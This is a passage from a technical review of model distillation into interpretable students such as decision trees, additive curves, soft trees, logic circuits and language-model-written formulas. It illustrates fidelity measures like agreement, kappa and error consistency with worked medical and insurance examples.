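| Probability of death | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Hard label | survives | survives | survives | dies | dies | dies |

A tree that can test only age has five possible cuts. The score for each cut is the sum of the squared differences between each target value and the average on its side of the cut. With hard labels, "dies" counts as 1 and "survives" as 0, and Gini impurity would rank the cuts in the same order.

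| Cut between ages | Error with hard labels | Error with soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 50 | 1.20 | 0.207 |
| 50 and 60 | 0.75 | **0.015** |
| 60 and 70 | **0** | 0.109 |
| 70 and 80 | 0.75 | 0.208 |
| 80 and 90 | 1.20 | 0.292 |

For the cut between 50 and 60, the soft labels average 0.05 on the left and 0.55 on the right. The squared distances from these averages are 0.0001 twice on the left, and 0.01, 0, 0.0025 and 0.0025 on the right. Together, the two sides add up to 0.0152.

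A tree trained on hard labels splits between 60 and 70, where the network's probability crosses 0.5 but rises only from 0.45 to 0.55. A tree trained on soft labels splits between 50 and 60, where the probability jumps from 0.06 to 0.45. Using log-odds instead of probabilities gives the same split here.

Which cut is better depends on the measure. The hard-label tree matches the network's class for all six patients. The soft-label tree matches it for five, because it groups the 60-year-old with the patients predicted to die. But the soft-label tree has an R² to the teacher of 0.96, compared with 0.69 for the hard-label tree, even when each hard-label leaf stores the average probability. The hard-label tree also stops after one split because both its leaves are pure, so it misses the jump after 50. The soft-label tree's second split falls between 60 and 70, and the tree then also matches the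 network's class for all six patients.

Soft labels can also produce smaller trees. Bai and colleagues compute impurity from averaged soft labels and stop splitting when the teacher's most probable class is the same for every example in a node. An ordinary tree may keep splitting because one example's true label differs from the rest, but the teacher often assigns such an example to the same class as the others. On a census dataset, a tree distilled from a random forest reached 86.2% accuracy with 2,286 nodes, while an ordinary tree reached 81.9% with 7,869. The differences were smaller on handwritten digits with a neural network as the teacher, where the student reached 88.6% with 5,173 nodes and the ordinary tree 87.6% with 5,957. Pruning would remove some of the same splits, but the researchers did not prune any of the trees, so part of the advantage may come from a weak baseline.

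### Getting the same tree twice

Distilling the same network twice with the same program can produce different trees, because each run draws different random points. Zhou and colleagues found that this happens when two candidate splits are nearly tied. Lu and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, explain how the variation grows further down the tree. The position of the first cut determines which points reach the nodes below it, so a small shift at the top can move the lower cuts by more and may even change which features they test.

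Lu and Lee prove that the choice of split converges as the number of teacher-labelled points grows, under three assumptions. There must be a single best split, the points must come uniformly at random from the whole range of the features, and the program must search greedily, choosing the best split at each node without looking ahead. The proof covers the common splitting criteria and both numerical and categorical features.

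Since any real sample is finite, the algorithm repeats the search for a split several times at each node, with new points each time. It picks the feature that is selected most often, then the most frequent cut on that feature. Taking the most frequent cut is safer than averaging. If six of ten runs cut age at 55 and four at 65, the average is 59, a cut that none of the runs produced.

The repeated runs also show how far to trust each test. Lu and Lee consider exact ties rare and harmless because tied splits are equally good, which is reasonable if the student will replace the network. But if age wins at the root in 55% of runs and urea in 45%, a reader who sees only the finished tree may conclude that the network relies mainly on age, even though a tree starting with urea would have been almost as faithful. Anyone who publishes a tree as a description of the network should therefore report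 these percentages next to its main splits.

With many features, uniform sampling also makes the tree fit mostly unusual combinations of values. With 20 features, only about one random point in a million falls in the middle half of every feature's range. Lu and Lee recommend uniform sampling for fewer than 20 continuous features and suggest looking for other schemes beyond that. TREPAN instead samples from an estimate of the real population, because a small tree cannot match the network everywhere and should match it best where real cases occur. The two approaches can give different trees for the same network, and both trees can be stable. Either tree may change if the network is retrained, since Lu and Lee's guarantee holds for one fixed teacher.

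Greedy search adds an error that more points cannot remove. If a network predicts death when exactly one of two conditions holds, each condition may look useless on its own, so a greedy program can skip both. According to Vidal and Ferry, several studies of trees trained on true labels found that searching for the best whole tree raised accuracy on new data by a few percentage points. Such searches become slow on large problems, so some recent programs search exhaustively near the top of the tree and greedily near the leaves.

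### PAC-distillation

All the methods so far use only the network's outputs. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, asks how much easier distillation becomes when the algorithm can also look inside the network. The theory adapts PAC-learning, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". For a teacher *f*, a student *g* and a distribution of inputs *D*, the error is

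error(*g*) = P[*g*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)], with *x* drawn from *D*

The student's error is 1 minus its agreement with the teacher on *D*. A class of teachers is (*ε*, *δ*)-distillable into a class of students if a single algorithm, for every teacher in the class and every distribution, returns a student with error at most *ε* with probability at least 1 − *δ*. The definition also includes the number of inputs the algorithm samples and the computing time it uses.

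A PAC-learning algorithm gets only labeled examples, while a PAC-distillation algorithm also gets the teacher itself, including its weights. Distillation can't be harder than learning, because the algorithm could always label examples with the teacher and learn from those. It can be far easier, because the algorithm can also test the teacher on inputs of its choice, which isn't possible with only random examples. Suppose a network has 100 yes-or-no features but uses only five. Given two inputs with different outputs, the algorithm can change half of the features in which they differ, check whether the output changes, and keep halving until it isolates one feature that matters.

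Boix-Adserà proves that if students can match every teacher in the class as closely as desired, the number of samples needed is proportional to ln(1/*δ*)/*ε*, however large the two classes are. For 95% confidence (*δ* = 0.05) of at most 5% error (*ε* = 0.05), that expression is about 60. The teacher is already known, so the samples only have to show which inputs are common. The result does not limit computing time. It also does not apply when no student can match the teacher well, as is usual with a small tree and a real network. The goal then is to come close to the best available student, and for some classes no finite number of samples guarantees even that.

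Finding a small tree through queries alone is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Boix-Adserà gets around this with an assumption about the network's inner workings, the linear representation hypothesis. Write *φ*(*x*) for the list of activations of all the internal neurons on input *x*. The hypothesis is that for every important intermediate condition *g* there are weights *w* such that

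*w* · *φ*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every input *x*, with ‖*w*‖ ≤ *τ*

For a tree, the intermediate conditions are the combinations of tests along each path from the root. If the network has in effect learned a tree with the path "over 70 and high urea", some weighted sum of its activations equals 1 for patients who meet both and 0 for everyone else. The limit *τ* on the size of the weights excludes conditions that only very large weights could recover from the activations.

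In the first of its two phases, the algorithm tests single conditions with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict whether the condition holds. It keeps the conditions that the probe predicts well, extends each by one more test, and probes again. Every path in the hidden tree extends a shorter path that also passes, so the search does not discard any path in the tree. The search also stays manageable because activations of limited size can represent only a limited number of these combinations of conditions with small weights, as Boix-Adserà proves.

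The second phase builds a tree from the surviving combinations. For each combination, the algorithm uses sampled inputs to estimate how often the network outputs 0 or 1 when that combination holds. It then finds the tree with the highest estimated agreement using dynamic programming, which solves subproblems once and reuses the answers. It compares whole trees, unlike a greedy algorithm. For uniformly distributed yes-or-no inputs, the running time grows polynomially with the number of features and the size of the tree. For other distributions, it can also double with each extra level of depth.

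Boix-Adserà tested the method on networks trained to imitate random trees with 100 yes-or-no features. The practical version kept a fixed number of the best combinations at each level. For trees of depth 3, keeping 50 recovered all five trees with about 1.4% of the probes an exhaustive search would need. At depth 5, keeping 1,000 recovered four of the five trees and matched the last on 97% of inputs, using about 0.02% of the probes. Keeping only 10 lowered the match to 69% to 81%.

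These tests show that when a network has learned a tree, its activations can reveal the tree's paths. They give no evidence about networks trained on medical records, which may not have learned anything like a small tree. Boix-Adserà acknowledges this, and suggests that finding conditions inside the network and then assembling them could produce other kinds of student. The approach also requires access to the activations, which a commercial system may not provide.

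### Exact copies of tree ensembles

When the teacher is a group of decision trees, the builder can avoid sampling. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, turn a forest into the smallest single tree that gives the same class on every possible input. Size can be measured by depth or by number of leaves.

The method works because each tree in the forest compares single features with thresholds. The thresholds divide the input space into boxes, and the forest's output is constant inside each box. The algorithm finds the shallowest tree that reproduces the forest's classes in a region made up of these boxes. If every box in the region has the same class, that tree is a single leaf. Otherwise, the algorithm compares possible cuts by solving the same problem for the regions on either side, and chooses the cut that gives the shallowest tree. It stores each answer for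 reuse and skips cuts that cannot improve the result.

The number of boxes grows quickly. Ten features with nine thresholds each produce ten billion boxes. Finding the smallest tree that copies the forest exactly is NP-hard, and so is checking that a proposed tree matches the forest everywhere. Vidal and colleagues solved the problem for small forests of ten trees, each with at most eight leaves. On a breast-cancer dataset with nine features, finding the shallowest tree took 39 seconds and finding the tree with the fewest leaves took 23 minutes. A faster variant took about one second and still guaranteed an exact copy, but its tree was 45% deeper than the shallowest possible.

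An exact copy can also be much harder to read than the forest. The breast-cancer forests had 61 leaves on average, while the shallowest exact copies had 2,279 and the copies with the fewest leaves had 890. The dataset has only 683 patients, so most of the 2,279 leaves contain none of them. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) warns that such a tree may grow too large to interpret. When Vidal and colleagues removed every split that had no training examples on one side, the breast-cancer trees shrank to 36 leaves and their accuracy fell from 95.3% to 94.6%. The smaller tree still matches the forest on every training example, but it is no longer guaranteed to match it on other inputs.

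A neural network does not generally divide its inputs into such boxes. Suppose age and urea both run from 0 to 1, and a network predicts death when their sum exceeds 1. The boundary is a diagonal line, which a tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate with a staircase. With 25 equal steps, the tree disagrees with the network on 1% of patients spread evenly over the square. Doubling the number of steps halves the disagreement, but no finite number removes it. If every feature is a yes-or-no answer, an exact tree exists, but with 20 features it may need about a million leaves. A tree that tests weighted sums of features can reproduce a diagonal boundary with a single test, but the reader then has to interpret the weights.

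## Fitting formulas, soft trees and logic circuits

A formula can represent a diagonal boundary with a sum of features, while a tree that tests one feature at a time has to approximate it with a staircase of splits. Formulas also handle gradual effects well, such as risk that rises a little with each year of age instead of jumping at a threshold. They do worse when a feature matters mainly in combination with another, which trees handle well.

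### Sums of curves

An additive student has the form

*g*(*x*) = *h*₀ + *h*₁(*x*₁) + *h*₂(*x*₂) + … + *h*ₚ(*x*ₚ)

where *h*₀ is a constant and each *h*ᵢ is a curve that depends on a single feature. To trace a prediction, a reader looks up one value on each curve and adds them. The pneumonia model with 56 terms has nearly this form, but its makers fitted it to the outcomes. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, fitted such curves to networks instead. They chose the curves whose sum had the smallest squared error against the network's logits on the training data. They built the curves either from many small trees or from splines, which are smooth curves made of joined polynomial pieces. The two versions followed the networks about equally well.

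An additive student cannot represent an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Suppose a network gives these log-odds of death to four equal-sized groups of patients.

| | Network | Best additive student |
|---|---|---|
| Neither old nor high urea | −3 | −3.5 |
| Old only | −2 | −1.5 |
| High urea only | −2 | −1.5 |
| Both | 1 | 0.5 |

In the network, old age adds 1 to the log-odds when urea is normal and 3 when it is high. The student can only add the same amount in both cases, and the best choice is the average, 2. For old patients with high urea, the network predicts a 73% risk of death and the student predicts 62%. The student still has an R² of 0.89 against the network, but its two curves don't show that age matters three times as much when urea is high.

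Some interactions do not show up in the curves. Tan and colleagues trained a network on an artificial function that included the product *x*₁*x*₂, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. At any value of *x*₁, the product averages zero over all values of *x*₂, so it does not change the best curve for *x*₁. When the function had no interactions, the student's root-mean-square error against the network, a measure of the typical gap between them, was 0.08. When the function included this product and two other interactions, the error was 0.35. The product has a standard deviation of 1/3, so if the network learned the product, it accounts for most of that error. Another interaction, |*x*₃| raised to the power 2|*x*₄|, does not average out, and it added a sharp peak to the curve for *x*₄. A reader who saw only that curve would attribute the peak to *x*₄ alone.

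How much this matters depends on the data. The table gives Tan and colleagues' results for students built from trees. Accuracy is root-mean-square error (lower is better) for the first two datasets, where the network predicts a number, and AUC (higher is better) for the others.

| Dataset | Network's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Student's error against the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
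| Loan risk scores | 1.91 | 2.35 | 1.74 |
| Magic | 0.941 | 0.908 | 1.78 |
| Pneumonia | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.35 |
| Credit | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.15 |

On the pneumonia and credit data, the student predicted as well as the network, so any interactions the network had learned added little to its accuracy. The pneumonia student still differed from the network by about 0.35 in log-odds, enough to turn a 10% risk into a 14% risk. On the bike data, the student's error was more than twice the network's. Interactions are likely there, since working days and Sundays have different busy hours. Adding terms for pairs of features can close such gaps, but each pair has to be drawn as a surface instead of a curve, and terms for three features are even harder to draw.

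The curves can expose a fault that nobody was looking for. The organisers of the competition that supplied the credit data had listed 16 features whose effect should always run in one direction. The student's curves did so for 15 of them, but the curve for the number of months since the applicant's most recent account rose where it should have fallen. Tan and colleagues then checked the network itself by setting this feature to a series of values for every applicant, and the prediction rose for 70% of applicants. This check is worth making whenever a student's curve looks odd, because a few queries can show whether the teacher behaves the same way.

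The student's curves are harder to interpret when features are correlated. In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) doubled the number of bike rentals in the data wherever the temperature was between 15 and 18, then retrained the network and distilled it again. A bump appeared in the temperature curve, as expected, but also in the curve for how warm it felt, a feature they had not used to make the change. The two features have a correlation of 0.988. The curves alone don't show whether the network or the student split the effect between them, so it is better to read the curves of closely related features together.

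The same researchers also trained an additive model directly on an artificial function without interactions. Its error was 0.02, compared with 0.14 for the network and 0.12 for the student distilled from it. Direct training was therefore better for prediction alone. But the direct model shows that a sum of curves can fit this function almost perfectly, so the places where the distilled curves are wrong show what the network failed to learn.

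### Insurance prices from a boosted model

Insurers in most countries have to document their pricing models for a regulator, so a formula is valuable to them even if it predicts slightly worse. *When stakes are high* (Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté, 2020) introduces maidrr, a procedure that turns any trained model into a pricing formula. The teachers in the paper were boosted models, which add up hundreds or thousands of small trees, but maidrr uses only the teacher's predictions, so it would also work with a neural network.

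It starts from partial dependence, which is the teacher's average prediction when one feature takes the same value for every customer. Repeating this for each value gives a curve. The procedure then sorts the feature's values into *k* groups with similar average predictions, and chooses *k* to minimise

Σ *w*(*z* − *z̃*)² + *λ* log *k*

Here *z* is the partial dependence at one value, *z̃* is the average for its group, and *w* is the share of customers with that value. A larger *λ* produces fewer groups, and a feature with only one group drops out of the formula. The procedure treats the teacher's strongest pairwise interactions in the same way. It then fits one coefficient per group to the customers' true claims rather than to the teacher's predictions.

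The resulting formula is short enough to read aloud. In one portfolio, it starts from 0.09 claims a year for an older man with no limit on his mileage. A limit of 8,000 kilometres multiplies that rate by 0.47, and being a woman multiplies it by 1.72. EU rules forbid insurers from using sex to set prices, and a regulator could find that factor in this formula and remove it.

Over six motor insurance portfolios, the misfit to the claims was on average 0.64% higher for maidrr's formulas than for the teachers, 1.97% higher for trees of depth four and 4.79% higher for plain linear formulas. The average R² to the teacher was 0.90 for maidrr, 0.78 for the trees and 0.75 for the linear formulas. Henckaerts and colleagues had trained the trees and linear formulas on the teacher's own predictions, so in this case the student's form mattered more for fidelity than its targets did.

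The small loss of accuracy is weak evidence that the formula matches its teacher. In the largest portfolio, the formula lost only 0.92% in accuracy, but its R² to the teacher's predictions was 0.78. Most drivers make no claim in a given year, and chance largely determines who does, so a student can miss about a fifth of the variation in the teacher's predictions without fitting the claims much worse. Henckaerts and colleagues also did not build the same kind of formula without a teacher, so their results don't show how much the boosted model contributed.

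### A separate formula for each case

A single linear formula often fails because the right weights differ from one part of the data to another. In *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026) therefore fit a new formula for every case they want to predict. Suppose *x*₀ is a car whose fuel economy we want to know, and *t*₀ is the teacher's prediction for it. The method has three steps.

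1. Compare the teacher with a single linear formula on data that neither has seen. The ratio of the formula's squared error to the teacher's is *μ*. If *μ* is 1 or less, the teacher offers no advantage, and the method uses the single formula for every car.
2. Give each training car *j* a weight *S*ⱼ proportional to exp(−(*t*ⱼ − *t*₀)²/*σ*²), where *t*ⱼ is the teacher's prediction for that car and *σ*² is the variance of those predictions. The weights add up to 1. Cars count as similar if the teacher expects similar fuel economy from them, even if they have little else in common.
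3. Choose the coefficients *c* that minimise

½ Σⱼ *S*ⱼ(*y*ⱼ − *c*·*x*ⱼ)² + (*μ*/2√*n*)(*t*₀ − *c*·*x*₀)² + *λ* Σᵢ|*c*ᵢ|

The first term fits the formula to the true fuel economy *y*ⱼ of similar cars. The middle term pulls the formula towards the teacher's prediction for this car, more strongly when *n*, the effective number of similar cars, is small. The last term is the lasso penalty, which keeps the formula sparse by setting many coefficients to exactly zero.

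With 235 training cars, *μ* was 2.03 and *n* was typically 141. The teacher's prediction therefore had a weight of 2.03/√141, or 0.17, compared with a total weight of 1 for all the real cars. The teacher was TabPFN, a network pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. The mean squared error on new cars was 10.81 for a single lasso formula, 5.25 for the teacher and 5.59 for the local formulas. Over 17 datasets, local distillation with this teacher always beat the single formula and recovered a median of 94% of the teacher's advantage over it.

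The drawback is that there is no single model to inspect. A hospital that used this method for pneumonia would have a formula for each patient, and would have to search all of them to find out whether asthma ever lowers the predicted risk. The next patient would still get a new formula that nobody had reviewed. The hospital would also have to keep the network, because every new formula depends on the network's prediction and on which patients the network treats as similar. Part of the reason for each prediction therefore remains hidden in the network.

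A local coefficient is also an unreliable guide to what would happen if a feature changed. Craig and colleagues tested this with an artificial function of three features where the true effect of *x*₃ is 2 + *x*₁ − *x*₂. The correlation between the fitted and true effects was 0.14 to 0.34 for *x*₃, compared with 0.63 to 0.79 for the other two features. Cases with very different values of *x*₁ − *x*₂ can get similar predictions from the teacher, so the method treats them as neighbours and returns roughly their average effect.

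Two additions recover some of the overview. Refitting each formula 100 times with a little random noise shows which features stay in it. For one car, weight stayed in every time and horsepower 70% of the time. Grouping cars with similar formulas then gives a rough map of the data. The number of cylinders helped predict fuel economy among the least efficient cars, and engine displacement among the most efficient, though neither appeared in the single formula.

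With many features, even a local formula can be too long to read. In a study of breast-cancer tumours with 17,322 genes as features, the typical local formula used 94 genes. Only about 15 of those stayed in the formula in more than 90% of the refits. A biologist can study that shorter list, but the prediction still uses all 94 genes.

### Soft decision trees

A soft decision tree combines formulas with branching. In Frosst and Hinton's version, the probability that an input *x* goes right at node *i* is

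*p*ᵢ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*β*(*w*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ)))

The node has one weight in *w*ᵢ for every feature, and *b*ᵢ is a constant. The number *β* sets how decisive the node is. If the sum in the inner brackets is 0.5, the probability of going right is 0.62 when *β* is 1 and 0.92 when *β* is 5. Each leaf stores one number *φ*ₖ for each class *k*, and softmax turns these numbers into the leaf's probabilities:

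*Q*ₖ = exp(*φ*ₖ)/Σⱼ exp(*φ*ⱼ)

The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along the path, so an input that goes right with probability 0.9 and then right again with probability 0.8 reaches the leaf on that path with probability 0.72.

The builder chooses the depth first, and gradient descent then adjusts all the nodes and leaves together. This avoids the greedy choice of one split at a time, but it needs a suitable loss. Frosst and Hinton describe theirs as the cross-entropy between the target and each leaf, weighted by the probability of reaching the leaf:

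*L* = −Σ *P*(leaf) Σₖ *T*ₖ ln *Q*ₖ

where *T*ₖ is the target probability for class *k* and the outer sum runs over the leaves. The equation printed in their paper takes a further logarithm of a sum that is never positive, so a builder should follow the description in words. This loss requires each leaf to give a good answer by itself, which suits a tree that answers from its most probable leaf.

Training can get stuck when a node sends nearly every input to the same branch, because the gradient there is then close to zero. Frosst and Hinton therefore added a penalty for uneven use of the two branches. They halved its strength at each level down, since an uneven split may be appropriate near the leaves.

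On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the network classified 99.21% of test images correctly. A soft tree of depth eight reached at most 94.45% when trained on the true labels and 96.76% when distilled from the network, so distillation closed about half the gap. On a dataset of printed letters, distillation raised accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%, closing only about a sixth of the gap to the teacher networks' 95.9%. Frosst and Hinton did not measure how often the trees agreed with the networks.

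Soft trees are easiest to read when the input is an image, because a reader can view a node's weights as a picture. One node in a smaller tree had to separate 3s from 8s, and its picture highlighted the two places where extra ink would close a 3 into an 8. The weights for a patient's record don't form a picture, so with the 46 features of the pneumonia data, a doctor would have to read 368 weights to follow a path through eight nodes.

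### Logic circuits

A logic circuit has no weights to interpret once training ends. During training, each gate in Suh and Jha's circuits is a smooth mixture of operations on two inputs, and values lie between 0 and 1 instead of being yes or no. For example, AND can become the product of the inputs, and OR their sum minus their product. With inputs of 0.9 and 0.4, AND gives 0.36 and OR gives 0.94, so a gate that is 70% AND and 30% OR outputs about 0.53.

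Training alternates between adjusting the gates' operations, along with the thresholds that turn measurements into conditions, while the wiring stays fixed, and adjusting the wiring while the operations stay fixed. To keep the search manageable, each gate is limited to eight candidate operations and eight possible connections. Every layer of these smooth stand-ins weakens the training signal as it travels back from the output, which makes deep circuits hard to train. Suh and Jha expected a teacher's soft labels to help by providing a richer signal at the output, and they applied the distillation loss in four ways.

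The joint search tuned the loss's two settings (the weight *α* and the temperature) together with the circuit's design. The grid search kept the design of the best ordinary circuit and tried 25 combinations of the two settings. Of the other two variants, one used the teacher only while training the gates and the other only while training the wiring. The table shows on how many of 20 datasets each variant had higher or lower balanced accuracy than a circuit trained without a teacher.

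| Variant | Higher | Lower | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint search | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Grid search | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Teacher for gates only | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Teacher for wiring only | 11 | 7 | 2 |
| Best of the four | 17 | 1 | 2 |

The largest gain was on a liver-disease dataset, where the grid search raised balanced accuracy from 59.38% to 74.93%. The other three variants gained 0.5 to 4.6 points on that dataset. Across all 20 datasets, the joint search gained only 0.2 points on average.

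The last row makes distillation look much more dependable than any single variant was. If the teacher made no difference, the ordinary circuit and the four distilled ones would be five equally good attempts. The ordinary circuit would then come first about one time in five, and the best distilled circuit would beat it on about 16 of the 20 datasets, hardly fewer than the 17 observed. The variants also differed widely. On a heart-failure dataset they ranged from 59.93% to 72.55%, while the ordinary circuit scored 67.03%. A builder can still try all four, but should choose among them on validation data and expect a smaller gain than the best test score suggests.

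Suh and Jha report accuracy and size but not fidelity, which can't be worked out from accuracy alone. On the liver data, the teacher scored 79.30% and the best circuit 74.93%. Given those scores, agreement between the two could be anywhere from 54% to 96%, with each class weighted equally.

The circuits vary widely in size as well as accuracy. The hepatitis C circuit from the first section uses 22 operations, compared with about 14,600 for its teacher. The joint search's circuit for a dataset of eye movements uses 1,908, too many for anyone to take in as a whole.

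Distillation clearly saved time in one trial. On a large census dataset, the usual search for a good circuit design took about 13 hours and reached 82.64% accuracy. With a teacher, Suh and Jha skipped the search, picked a large design arbitrarily, and reached 82.60% in about three hours.

### Formulas written by a language model

The builder can also let a language model choose the terms. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a tool for running short programs that could query a prediction model but not look inside it. The models predicted death, or death and dependency together, six months after a stroke, from 25 facts recorded when patients entered a large trial. For each outcome, Liu and Yang trained a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine (a sum of curves with up to ten pairwise terms),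 a set of boosted trees and a neural network. They also made three copies of each model, each with one planted flaw, giving 32 models in all.

GPT-6 Astra examined every model three times, typically taking 16 minutes and using the tool 12 times. Each time it had to write a formula for the model's log-odds, which could use plain terms, products of two features and hinge terms. A hinge term such as 0.04 × max(age − 70, 0) adds nothing up to age 70 and 0.04 for each year after that. For comparison, an analyst's method fitted 42 terms to each model's log-odds, mainly one per feature, with curves for age, blood pressure and the delay before treatment. The table shows R² against the model and the average absolute difference in log-odds, both on later patients.

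| Model described | R², GPT-6 Astra | R², analyst | Difference, GPT-6 Astra | Difference, analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.010 | 0.077 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 | 0.085 | 0.155 |
| Boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.141 | 0.209 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 0.269 | 0.302 |
| All 32 models | 0.976 | 0.959 | 0.126 | 0.186 |

The neural networks were the hardest to describe, although Liu and Yang had expected the boosted trees to be. A difference of 0.269 in log-odds turns a 50% risk into a 57% risk. Giving GPT-6 Astra the weights of the two unflawed networks raised the R² only from 0.947 to 0.951.

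These formulas had a median of 128 terms, about 25 of them products, so each of the 25 features appears in several places. A clinician could calculate a prediction from such a formula but could not see at a glance how age affects it. The analyst's formulas left 4.1% of the variance unexplained, while GPT-6 Astra's left 2.4% but had three times as many terms. Liu and Yang did not ask GPT-6 Astra for 42 terms or allow the analyst 128, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from choosing better terms and how much from using more of them.

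GPT-6 Astra also had to list each model's problems. A planted flaw could be a group of patients whose risk the model put too low, a risk factor with its effect reversed, or a sudden step in risk at an arbitrary cut-off. A formula can have a high R² and still miss a flaw that affects few patients, so finding flaws needs a separate test. GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts and nearly always listed it first. All three failures were on the model with the smallest reversed effect. A script that Liu and Yang wrote to detect the flaws found all 24, but they knew which kinds to look for. The instructions to GPT-6 Astra also named the three kinds, so the study does not show how well it would find other kinds.

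The reports contained many false alarms alongside the true flaws. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed a test that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of these were real features of the model but too small to pass, typically little steps in models that consist of steps. The program could not find the rest, 15% of all checkable problems, in either the model's average behaviour or a sizeable share of patients. On the unflawed models, 21 of 24 attempts still reported at least one problem.

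GPT-6 Astra's last task was to read the models and list relationships that a doctor would not expect. It listed 601 from the eight unflawed models, and 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. Liu and Yang then kept only the relationships that also held in the training data, and a third of those held in the later patients. Relationships found by a simple statistical search of the training data, without using the models, held in later patients about as often.

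## Measuring how closely the student follows the teacher

A builder has to measure fidelity directly, because it can vary widely for the same teacher and student accuracies. Suppose a pneumonia network misdiagnoses 100 of 1,000 test patients and its student misdiagnoses 120. With two possible answers, the models disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If the student repeats all 100 of the network's errors and adds 20 of its own, the two models agree on 98% of patients. If they never err on the same patient, they disagree on 220 patients and agree on only 78%. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.90 × 0.88 of patients and both are wrong on 0.10 × 0.12, so they agree on 80.4%.

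| | No shared errors | Independent errors | 60 shared errors | 100 shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on all patients | 78% | 80.4% | 90% | 98% |
| Agreement where the network is right | 86.7% | 88% | 93.3% | 97.8% |
| Agreement where the network is wrong | 0% | 12% | 60% | 100% |
| Error consistency | −0.12 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.90 |

A student that has learned the task well will usually match the network where the network is right, even if it copied nothing. Shared errors are better evidence of copying. With 60 shared errors, the student repeats five times as many of the network's mistakes as it would if their errors were independent. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) separates agreement on correct predictions from agreement on errors to examine what a student learned from its teacher.

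The last row of the table summarizes this in one number, a score used by Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) in *Beyond accuracy*. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected from independent errors, here 80.4%, divided by the difference between 100% and that expected agreement. For 90% agreement, the score is (0.90 − 0.804)/(1 − 0.804), or 0.49. It cannot reach 1 here, even when the student repeats every error, because the two models are not equally accurate. With more than two classes, the score can also mislead, because two models that are always wrong get a perfect score even if they give different wrong answers, as Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*.

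Shared errors also make a faithful student a poor check on its teacher. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) considers two models with error rates of 10% and 5%. They are both wrong on 0.5% of inputs if their errors are independent, but on up to 5% if they are not. Someone who trusted every answer the two models agreed on could therefore accept ten times as many errors as expected.

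### Agreement and rare classes

Agreement is

*A* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [*t*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ]

where *n* is the number of test inputs, *t*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ are the classes that teacher and student choose for input *i*, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It is easy to interpret, because 1 − *A* is the share of decisions that would change if the student took over from the teacher.

High agreement can mean very little when one class is rare. Suppose a teacher flags 50 of 1,000 patients as high-risk. A student that never flags anyone agrees with the teacher on 95% of patients. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

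*κ* = (*A* − *A*ₑ)/(1 − *A*ₑ)

Here *A*ₑ is the agreement expected if the student kept its overall rate of flagging but chose whom to flag at random. It is calculated by multiplying the share of inputs that the teacher puts in each class by the share that the student puts there, then adding up the results. For the student that never flags anyone, *A*ₑ is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, so kappa is 0. The table compares this student with two others.

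| Student | Agreement | Kappa | Teacher's flags matched | Teacher's non-flags matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nobody | 95% | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Flags 50 patients, 30 of them correctly by the teacher | 96% | 0.58 | 60% | 97.9% |
| Flags 100 patients, including all 50 of the teacher's | 95% | 0.64 | 100% | 94.7% |

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that when student and teacher assign each class at the same rate, kappa is the share of the teacher's answers the student would have to copy to reach the same agreement if it chose the rest at random at those rates. The kappa of 0.58 therefore corresponds to a student that copies 58% of the teacher's answers and flags 5% of the remaining patients at random, which would match about 30 of the teacher's 50 flags.

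This interpretation fails when the rates differ. The third student flags everyone the teacher flags, but it flags twice as many patients overall, so its kappa cannot exceed 0.64. The last two columns of the table show its behaviour more clearly. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) report fidelity as this pair of numbers, which they call the true-positive and true-negative rates. A hospital could accept the third student's extra flags but reject the second student for missing 20 patients, and neither agreement nor kappa separates these two kinds of error.

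Kappa also tends to be higher when both models are accurate, even if their errors are unrelated. Suppose two classes are equally common, and two models are each right 90% of the time with independent errors. They agree on 82% of inputs, and since chance agreement is 50%, kappa is 0.64, but their error consistency is 0. Both measures correct for chance agreement, but kappa calculates it from how often each model predicts each class, while error consistency uses how often each model is right. A paper that reports "kappa" therefore needs to specify which of the two it means.

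### Differences between probabilities

Agreement and kappa use only the chosen classes, so a 49% risk of death from the teacher and a 51% risk from the student count as a disagreement. When both models output probabilities, it is better to compare those as well. Write *p*ᵢ for the teacher's probability of death for patient *i*, and *q*ᵢ for the student's. The two simplest measures are

mean absolute difference = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ|

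mean squared difference = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)²

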